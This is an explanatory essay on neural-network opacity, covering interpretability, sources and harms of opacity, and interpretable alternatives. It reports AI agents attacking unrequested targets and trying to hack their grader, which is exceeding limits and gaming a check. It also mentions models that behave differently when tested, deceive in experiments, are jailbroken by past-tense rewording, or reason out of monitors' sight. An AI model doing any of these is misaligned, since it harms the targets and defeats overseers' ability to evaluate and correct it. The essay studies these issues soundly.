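# The black box problem of neural networks and the harms attributed to it

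## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the program does with any input. The largest networks have trillions of them. Programmers design the layout of the units, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights from examples. Neural networks are used to run chatbots, analyze medical scans, steer cars and score loan applications.

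People call a neural network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. The phrase has no single known author. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that AI systems are usually described this way and that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application gives a certain output for a given input. Opacity is a broader term for people's inability to tell how or why a system produces its outputs, whatever the reason. It is blamed for many harms, from cars that swerve to loan refusals that nobody can contest. Whether it deserves the blame depends on what people cannot see, who those people are, and what they would do if they could see it.

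### How training sets the weights

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure from which today's methods descend. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by the weights on their connections, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. It applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

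Training begins with small random weights, so the first outputs are worthless. For each example $c$ and each output unit $j$, the procedure compares the actual output $y$ with the desired output $d$ and adds up the squared differences:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

The training procedure then works backwards from the output layer and computes the slope $\partial E/\partial w$ for every weight $w$, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little. It moves each weight a small step against its slope, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step, and repeats the process. A language model is trained in much the same way, but with a different error formula, billions of weights, and the next word of a text as the desired output.

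The formula has no term for the hidden units and none that favours weights a person could read. The examples don't specify what a hidden unit should stand for either, so any arrangement that lowers $E$ is acceptable. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) concludes that developers do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem, because they choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the final values of the weights. This is also why training produces subtle solutions that no programmer would have written. But a trained network has no equivalent of the source code in which a programmer sets down the steps of ordinary software.

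### Two networks small enough to print

It is tempting to think that the trouble is only size, and that anyone could read a network if it were small enough. A good test is ARC's *AlgZoo*, a set of miniature networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published in January 2026. One of them has two hidden neurons, call them A and B, and ten weights, each either +1 or −1. It takes in two numbers, one after the other, and these are its complete instructions:

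- A's new value is the incoming number, minus A's old value, plus B's old value.
- B's new value is minus the incoming number, plus A's old value, minus B's old value.
- Both start at zero, and any negative result becomes zero.
- After the second number, output 1 is A − B and output 2 is B − A. The larger output is the answer.

Most readers will not see what the network does even with all ten weights in front of them. When the network receives 5, A holds 5, while B comes to −5 and so holds 0. When it then receives 3, A comes to 3 − 5 + 0 = −2 and so holds 0, while B comes to −3 + 5 − 0 = 2. Output 1 is −2 and output 2 is 2, so the answer is "the second". For any two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the outputs are $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so the network identifies the smaller number.

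ARC's researchers built that one by hand, after studying a trained network of the same shape. The 1986 paper has an example of a rule that a network learned in training. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units to report whether the six digits read the same backwards. It could do this after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. The weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2.

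Those numbers encode a test for symmetry, although nothing labels them as one. Weights at mirror positions are equal and opposite, so they cancel for a symmetrical pattern such as 101101: 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so its sum is also zero. Both units then stay off, and the output comes on. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no asymmetrical pattern can cancel. The pattern 100101, for instance, gives −7.2 at one hidden unit and +7.1 at the other, and the second unit switches on and suppresses the output.

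Training the network again may not produce these numbers. cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a modern re-run of the experiment, started from 30 different random settings. Of the 20 runs that solved the task completely, 17 arrived at the 1 : 2 : 4 ratio, with the large and small weights in varying positions, and three arrived at a somewhat different arrangement. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of networks and also found that those that performed a task equally well sometimes differed dramatically inside. So a person who has worked out how one network works cannot assume that the next works the same way.

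The work also gets hard quickly as networks grow. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one its researchers seriously tried to understand has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons compute (mostly running maximums) but got stuck on the rest. ARC's standard is strict. An explanation counts only if it lets someone deduce the network's accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as trial runs using the same amount of computing would measure it. By that standard, these small networks remain open problems, and Hilton (2026) still calls them remarkably challenging to interpret fully in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

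### Words for what is inside

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and four of its terms come up constantly.

An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a particular input, so it changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a property that the activations represent. Rumelhart and colleagues trained another small network on the family relationships of 24 people, 12 English and 12 Italian, and found one hidden unit that mainly separated the two nationalities and another that tracked a person's generation, though neither fact appeared in the input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain certain information. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder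 is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list of candidates, in the hope that a person can understand each one. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, uses the term circuit in *on optimism for interpretability* for a group of features that together carry out a step of the computation.

Researchers use a second network to interpret the first because single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks with more features than neurons combine unrelated features in the same neuron. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a misreading and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in the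 largest models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The digest also reports sceptical replies from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton, who said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

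These estimates are so far apart partly because they measure different things. A neuron is legible if a person can say what it responds to, but ARC considers a model understood if a person can tell from its weights how well it will perform. The 432-weight network has several legible neurons, yet nobody at ARC could explain its accuracy. Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis.

### Who cannot see, and what

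At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany showed a slide that read "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry (2026), who was in the audience, replies in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that the slide combines two claims. The first is that people cannot look inside, which is true of customers who send text to a company's server but not of anyone who has the weights. The second is that people do not yet fully understand what they find there, which is true of everyone.

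Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, had drawn a finer version of this distinction in 2016, identifying three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency withholds the model, its training data or its documentation. The second is lack of technical literacy, which leaves a system opaque to people who cannot read code or statistics, even if everything is public. The third is inscrutability, which remains even for a trained reader with full access, because the learned numbers have no readable meaning. These sources call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can make up for a layperson's lack of training, but neither can make the 432 weights interpretable.

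*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is shallow when the person affected does not know how a decision was made but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells an applicant only that "the system has decided". It is standard when the experts do not know either, which is what most people mean by a black box. It is deep when even the best expert could not remove it. Müller's case for deep opacity concerns data, not weights. Nobody can say what a supposedly anonymous dataset might reveal once someone combines it with another dataset or invents a better method of analysis, and making the network perfectly readable would not change that.

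Both schemes rest on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2009 that a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Zednik applies this to a system that scores loan applicants. The teller needs to know which boxes to fill in, the engineer which internal variables to change, and the regulator whether the system obeys the law on discrimination. A complete print-out of the weights would serve none of them well. Zednik observes that engineers usually have the weights already and are often the first to ask for an explanation.

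### The harms on the list

The worry is older than current systems. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee by training it on camera images of the road while he drove. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that a few minutes of training seemed to be enough, until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel. Back in the laboratory, he tested how the network responded to many different images and eventually found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road ran. The bridge had no grass. Such a pattern is now called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason and fails elsewhere.

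Most lists of black-box harms start with this kind of reliability problem and then add others. Zednik writes that users will not trust the machine, engineers cannot improve it, regulators cannot tell whether it handles data fairly and securely, and citizens cannot exercise their rights under the European Union's data protection law. Müller mainly lists hidden bias, consent that cannot be informed, and anonymity that nobody can guarantee. Scientific American adds that networks mistake black-and-yellow stripes for a school bus, and that banks may have no reason to give for refusing a loan, though the law requires one.

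Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended, was added later. In slides quoted by Henry, Shoshany links it to the black box problem through testing, because good test results prove little about a model's goals if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar but broader argument. Copyright is on none of these lists, but it belongs with privacy because both raise the question of memorisation, the storing of training material in a model's weights so that the model can reproduce it closely. The five headings are therefore reliability, fairness, alignment, privacy and copyright.

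### How a lack of knowledge can do harm

Opacity is a lack of knowledge, so it contributes to a harm only when someone who lacks that knowledge therefore fails to do something. This can happen in four ways.

1. Opacity may conceal a fault. Nobody notices that the network steers by grass until the grass runs out.
2. It may block repair. People know that the system misbehaves, but cannot find what to change, or cannot change it without breaking something else.
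3. It may prevent assurance. Nobody has found a fault, and nobody can show that there is none.
4. It may withhold reasons owed to a person. The decision may even be correct, but the applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification, as Müller points out, and gets only a result.

The toy networks help show the difference between concealment and lack of assurance, which are easy to confuse. The symmetry network has only 64 possible inputs, so anyone can quickly test them all and be certain that it works without understanding its weights. There are more than $10^{270}$ possible black-and-white pictures of just 30 by 30 dots, so nobody can test every input to a network that looks at pictures. Assurance has to come from somewhere else, possibly from reading the weights. ARC's trained ten-weight network gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries. A thousand random trials would most likely find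 no errors, but ARC calculated the error rate from the weights in a handful of operations. It is unclear whether anything similar can work for a model with billions of weights.

Once opacity's role in a harm has been identified, it helps to judge how much blame it deserves by imagining that the people concerned understood the model completely, while the training data, the owner's interests, the law and everything else stayed the same, and then asking whether the harm would shrink. Sometimes it clearly would not. A bank that knows the reasons for its decisions but withholds them would still withhold them, because the problem is secrecy. A system trained on biased police records would still have learned from them, though someone might catch the problem before the system was used. It also matters who understands the model. An engineer's understanding of a loan model does not help the applicant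 until someone passes it on in a usable form.

Nobody can yet run this experiment on a large model, so the answer has to come from narrower evidence, which varies considerably in strength. A link between opacity and a harm is well supported if a test or documented case shows that seeing inside the model changed the outcome, under conditions reasonably close to real use. It is partly supported if the evidence suggests this but is weaker, because researchers planted the fault themselves, the results are mixed, or a real case shows that opacity played a part but not that seeing inside would have helped. It is speculative if it rests on argument alone.

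The evidence partly supports blaming opacity for the failure of Pomerleau's Humvee. Opacity concealed the fault, and if Pomerleau could have read from the weights before the drive that the network was following the grass, he presumably would not have needed to grab the wheel. But a query-only audit, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, found the fault. The same tests might also have caught it a week earlier if they had included a few pictures of bridges. The network learned the shortcut because grass had always run alongside the road in the training drives.

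## The case that opacity lies behind many harms

The broadest case against opacity concerns many kinds of problems, in systems far larger than Pomerleau's small network. In a leading version of it, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that many of the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) "are ultimately consequences of this opacity" and would be much easier to deal with if people could interpret the models. If he is right, work on interpretability is unusually valuable, because progress on it would help with many other problems.

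The argument starts from the fact that training, rather than a programmer, determines how a neural network works. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers are like gardeners who choose a plant and put up a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape the plant will take.

### Seven problems with one proposed source

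Amodei begins with misalignment. Developers cannot tell from a model's internal mechanisms whether it will cause harm they never intended, so they struggle to rule such harm out. Ordinary testing helps less if the worry is that the model is deceptive. Amodei compares such testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach the questioner something but is obviously unreliable.

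The danger is also hard to prove. By April 2025, models had lied or deceived in many experiments, but researchers had guided the training somewhat artificially, and nobody had solid evidence of power-seeking in the real world. Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun", because only someone who could see inside a model would catch it planning to deceive. People who think the danger is imaginary cannot show that a model is harmless either.

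This claim is now partly out of date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. He gives this as one of two reasons why companies should slow down. Nobody needed to read any weights to see that the attacks had happened, but explaining them may require looking inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that investigations of unwanted behaviour at Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The 2025 essay had singled out a general intention to gain power as something that looking inside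 a model might reveal, and an attack alone does not establish that intention.

Amodei argues that opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and Amodei writes that people can discover one only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might find out what dangerous knowledge it has and block all jailbreaks systematically.

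Firms also avoid using models in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can fully limit their errors, and a few mistakes could do great damage. The essay describes opacity as a literal legal barrier to using them in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

The last two are further from what most people would call a harm. Models now predict DNA and protein data well, but scientists often cannot understand the patterns behind the predictions and so gain little biological insight from them. Nobody can judge whether a model is sentient or might become so. Asking the model would not settle the question, because developers could accidentally train it to report that it is fine when it is not.

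### What developers understand, and what they can repair

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives strong backing to the complaint about limits on errors. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, provided guidance for the report. It concludes that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Available explanation methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind for AI, which makes it harder to write safety standards and to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

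But the same experts discuss ten challenges in managing the risks of AI, and the difficulty of explaining outputs is only one of them. Another is that training objectives capture only part of what developers intend. Companies also keep information about their training data private, and they may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if they delay a release to run more tests.

Amodei mostly treats opacity as an obstacle to finding faults. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a May 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues in part that opacity may also stop people from repairing faults they already know about. Making models larger has improved many abilities, but some failures persist or get worse. The paper's examples are hallucinations (fluent but false statements), bias, catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones) and adversarial brittleness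 (failure on inputs that someone has altered to cause it). If a much larger model fails in the same way, a shortage of capacity probably isn't the reason. Standard tests detect these failures but not their causes. Someone who knew the cause could design a fix, and even a partial insight could rule out some explanations.

In one of their examples, from robotics, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model, to find the demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. They then matched or beat the best previous results with 33% of the original training data.

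The argument is stronger evidence against capacity as the explanation than it is for an explanation in the weights. If capacity is not to blame, the cause could still be the training data or the training objective, and people can study both without interpreting a network's insides. Bengio and colleagues mention a model trained to predict the next word, although its developers want accurate and helpful answers. This mismatch could account for some hallucinations, and anyone can see it in the training formula. A developer who suspects it can change the objective and check whether the hallucinations become rarer.

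Orgad and colleagues wrote their paper because of mounting concern that much interpretability research has had little practical effect. Researchers cite interpretability papers but mostly don't credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. On AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering a language model's behaviour, plain prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often beat interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues blame poor incentives, toy-sized experiments and weak comparisons, but they think it is far too early to give up. They count an insight as actionable only if it guides a decision that someone would not otherwise have made, and they acknowledge that the successes are a relatively small part of the literature.

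### An obstacle is not the same as a cause

In his central sentence, Amodei claims both that many risks are consequences of opacity and that they would be easier to address without it. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, just as aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

The number of harms attributed to opacity does not show that opacity causes them. A dark cellar makes it harder to find a leaking pipe, a frayed wire and a rat, but the dark caused none of them. A lamp would help someone find all three, though each would still have to be dealt with separately. Opacity could likewise make many harms harder to find even if each has a separate cause.

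Opacity can contribute to harm even though it seldom creates the fault in a model. Faults come from training, from the data and the objective that developers chose, but people may use a faulty model because they cannot see what is wrong with it. How much opacity contributes depends on how much of the harm would remain if people understood the model completely, and this varies a great deal among the harms attributed to opacity.

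| Problem | What opacity is said to do | What would remain with complete understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that nobody can predict or rule out | Conceal the fault and prevent assurance | Training could still produce bad goals, and someone would have to remove them |
| Little evidence for or against danger | Conceal danger and prevent assurance of safety | Companies could keep their findings secret |
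| Jailbreaks that people find only by trial | Conceal the gaps and prevent assurance that none are left | People would still try to misuse models |
| Errors without known limits | Prevent assurance | Some errors, but with known limits |
| Uses that the law closes off | Withhold reasons | Lenders would still have to pass the reasons on |
| Scientific predictions that nobody can explain | Withhold an explanation, though nobody is owed one | Very little |
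| Possible sentience that nobody can judge | Prevent assurance | Disagreement about which computations amount to feeling |

Amodei's later writing fits this picture better than the 2025 sentence does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on three factors: how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it (opacity), and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

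A good reply is that the word "obstacle" understates what is missing. In most engineering, understanding is a stage of building the thing. An engineer calculates a bridge's loads before anyone pours the concrete, and if nobody did so and the bridge falls down, investigators will blame the missing calculation as well as the weak beam. Programmers go through this stage too, because they cannot write code without deciding what it should do. Developers of neural networks skip it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what the models learn. Interpreting the trained network would then mean doing the missing design work late. Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about architecture, saying that improvements now come largely from trial and error and that interpretability could replace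 some of the guesswork.

This reply is right about many cases. If a developer would have fixed or withheld a model after seeing a fault in it, opacity is part of why the harm occurred. The reply is weaker when a company knows about a problem and releases the model anyway. The bridge comparison also slightly understates developers' responsibility. The engineer neglected a calculation that the profession knew how to do, whereas nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for a large model. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the decision to build and sell such systems without that check, rather than to opacity.

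The reply also assumes that understanding a model would in practice make it safer. Barez and colleagues devote their whole survey to that question. They see a need for such understanding because models' abilities have grown faster than knowledge of how they work, and because safety measures based on behaviour can fail on a model that only appears to be aligned. Yet they find it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some leading developers already use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations, but researchers still need to establish whether and how it offers practical advantages over existing approaches.

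### Misuse, science and sentience

The link between opacity and misuse is speculative. A model gives dangerous help only if it has the relevant knowledge and its safeguards fail. Developers can limit the knowledge without interpreting the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. The 2025 essay's account of safeguards still describes normal practice. Jailbreaks have become harder to find, but simple rewordings, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, have got past safety training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes relying on people who try to break the company's safeguards, including hundreds of participants in a scheme that pays for jailbreaks, and states that the company cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its goal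 for January 2027 is a better search, probably with a lot of automation, which would still find jailbreaks by trial. Nobody has shown that examining a model's internals would reveal every jailbreak, and it would not reveal whether a question about a virus came from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

Science is the one item on the list where opacity is nearly the whole problem, because the loss is that biologists, for example, cannot understand a prediction. Orgad and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and found that grandmasters could learn from them. The link is therefore well supported for chess. It is partly supported for biology, where Amodei points to recent papers in which interpretability helped people understand predicted patterns. However, the loss is of a possible benefit, and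 a prediction that nobody understands can still be useful.

The sentience claim is speculative and likely to remain so for some time. Amodei suggests that a model found to be a superficial pattern-matcher would probably not deserve moral consideration, while computation resembling that of animal or human brains might be evidence that it does. Such evidence would be useful, especially because a model's reports about itself are so unreliable. But even a complete description of a model's computation would not settle whether it is sentient, because philosophers disagree about which computations involve feeling. Researchers also have no confirmed case of a sentient model on which to test a method for detecting sentience.

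### The 2027 target

Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a more ambitious bet that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it would become a true "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. He considered the work urgent because he expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

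As of early December 2026, the nearer target looks very unlikely to be met by the start of 2027 and doubtful by the end of that year. Anthropic set itself a much narrower goal for October 2026. It aimed to incorporate findings from interpretability research into its alignment assessments and to check its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. Interpretability tools had already helped some teams in this kind of auditing exercise by 2025. On 3 December, Lindsey reported that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main effort from seeking a full understanding of how models work to research likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar shift at Google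 DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems.

Lindsey explains the change of plan partly by saying that the need has grown. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, methods that use only a model's outputs will catch less, and opacity will conceal more than it did when the essay appeared.

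Amodei has also changed his mind about how to gain time to solve the problem. In 2025 he doubted that companies could slow down at all, and hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. By September 2026 he was asking companies to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

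## The case for building models that people can read

Amodei hopes that researchers will learn to see inside opaque models in time. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers don't need opaque models for many high-stakes decisions, such as who gets a loan or parole. She says they could instead build readable models, whose own calculations a person can follow, with little or no loss of accuracy. If she is right, the people who chose opaque models are to blame for much of the harm that opacity does in these fields.

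Readable models can be very short. Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences, which predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use. An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the list $f$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

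$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training cases and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

### Explanations that come afterwards

Many developers prefer to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. For example, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten.

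Running both models and comparing their answers could catch those cases. But agreement is only weak evidence that the explanation is right, because two models can reach the same answer from different facts. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation based on race could match most of its predictions and still be false about how it works.

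Rudin doesn't rule out perfect explanations, but argues that they make the original network unnecessary. For example, "pick the smaller number" is an exact account of ARC's hand-built ten-weight network, so anyone who has that rule can use it instead of the network.

The argument is weaker against explanations that cover only one decision. A bank can tell an applicant that they would have gotten the loan with $1,000 less debt, and it can check this by rerunning the model with that one change. Rudin replies that the smallest change that would alter the decision differs from person to person, and that such an explanation doesn't help anyone weigh facts the model never received. For example, a judge who knows that a crime was much worse than the formal charge cannot tell how far to raise a black box's score.

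Rudin mainly criticised explanations that imitate a model's outputs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to tools that examine a model's internals. They note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random versions have matched fully trained ones on some tests. They attribute these problems to ordinary training, which does nothing to favour readable structure. They work at Guide Labs, a start-up that builds such structure into language models, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

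### Many models that are about equally good

Why should a readable model be as accurate as a black box? Rudin's answer relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many datasets allow many different models that fit about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models whose loss, or error, is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best:

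$$R = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model in the collection.

Suppose a bank tries five models on 1,000 past loans. A neural network gets 200 wrong, a large set of decision trees 203, an additive model 206, a six-question scorecard 209 and a single rule about income 260. If the bank sets $\varepsilon$ at one percentage point, the set includes every model with at most 210 mistakes, so it includes the scorecard but not the income rule. If the bank chooses the scorecard over the network, it makes nine more mistakes per 1,000 loans but gets a model that fits on an index card. It may also refuse different people than it would with the network, even though the total numbers of mistakes are close.

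A real Rashomon set can contain a vast number of models. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can read.

### Why noise favours simple models

Data are noisy when the inputs do not determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers can have identical files, but one loses a job and defaults. In the August interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Scallan (2026) reports Rudin's view that data on loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to support complex models. Rudin found this obvious from experiments but had trouble persuading people, so looked for a proof.

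Simple arithmetic shows part of the reason. Suppose that with perfect records a complex model is wrong 2% of the time and a simple rule 6%. If a share $\rho$ of the outcomes is then flipped at random, a model whose error rate was $e$ will appear to be wrong at a rate of $\rho + (1 - 2\rho)e$. When $\rho$ is 30%, the error rates become 30.8% and 32.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. The measurements also become less precise, because on 1,000 test cases chance typically moves the complex model's score by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 before. If $\varepsilon$ is two points, the simple rule is now in the Rashomon set, although it is no more accurate than before.

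Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, trace a longer route in four steps. They first prove that random errors in the outcomes increase the variance of a model's loss, written $\sigma^2$. They then prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on new cases, $L(f)$, than on its training data, $\hat{L}(f)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the Rashomon set satisfies

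$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of models in the set. This limit gets looser as the variance rises and tighter as the number of training examples $n$ grows. In the third step, analysts see their models doing badly on held-out data and switch to a simpler type, such as decision trees with fewer levels. In the fourth, a larger share of the models of that simpler type turn out to be close to the best one. Semenova and colleagues showed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

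The theorems make a good simple model likely but not certain. The formula sets an upper limit on the gap but doesn't show that the gap grows, and the third step depends on what analysts choose to do. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as a certificate that simpler accurate models exist, but only under suitable assumptions, mainly that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that datasets with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct. A mathematically simple model may also still be too hard for a loan officer to follow.

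Rudin came to this view through practical work. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York City's power grid. The data included repair tickets that dispatchers had typed in a hurry and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Rudin told Scallan that the black box was a disaster in use because it led to nonsensical repair suggestions. When the team switched to simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above what the black boxes had achieved.

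Opacity did block repair in this case, although it was mostly the data that needed repairing. Rudin's account doesn't show how well a black box would have done on the corrected data. It might have done equally well, but the team would first have needed the readable model to find the corrections.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

Most recent comparisons for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, use additive models. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each fact and adds them up:

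$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Each $f$ can have almost any shape, and a person can read it as a graph, for instance of risk against age. Such a graph can reveal a dangerous pattern, as it did in a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Some versions add terms that each depend on two facts.

On average, these models do about as well as black boxes. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets and found that neither was consistently better. Additive models were particularly competitive on smaller datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 datasets in which seven additive models were competitive in accuracy with five black boxes.

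Models that people can read sometimes score almost the same as opaque ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model, which is readable, scored 0.8430 on health survey data. CatBoost and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.8439 and 0.8430, and a neural network scored 0.8432. The best score, 0.8440, came from TabICL, a tabular foundation model (a large network trained in advance on many tables). TabICL took about 19 minutes of computing to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

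Other results are less favourable to readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and ordinary decision trees with XGBoost on seven datasets. On one, logistic regression scored nearly as well as XGBoost (0.701 against 0.716). On another it scored 0.358 against 0.974, although a decision tree reached 0.932. On a third, the better of the two simple models scored only 0.448 against 0.638. Rudin would reply that plain linear models are too simple and that standard decision-tree algorithms don't find the best trees. That is a fair answer to the second result, but better readable models might not close the gap on the third.

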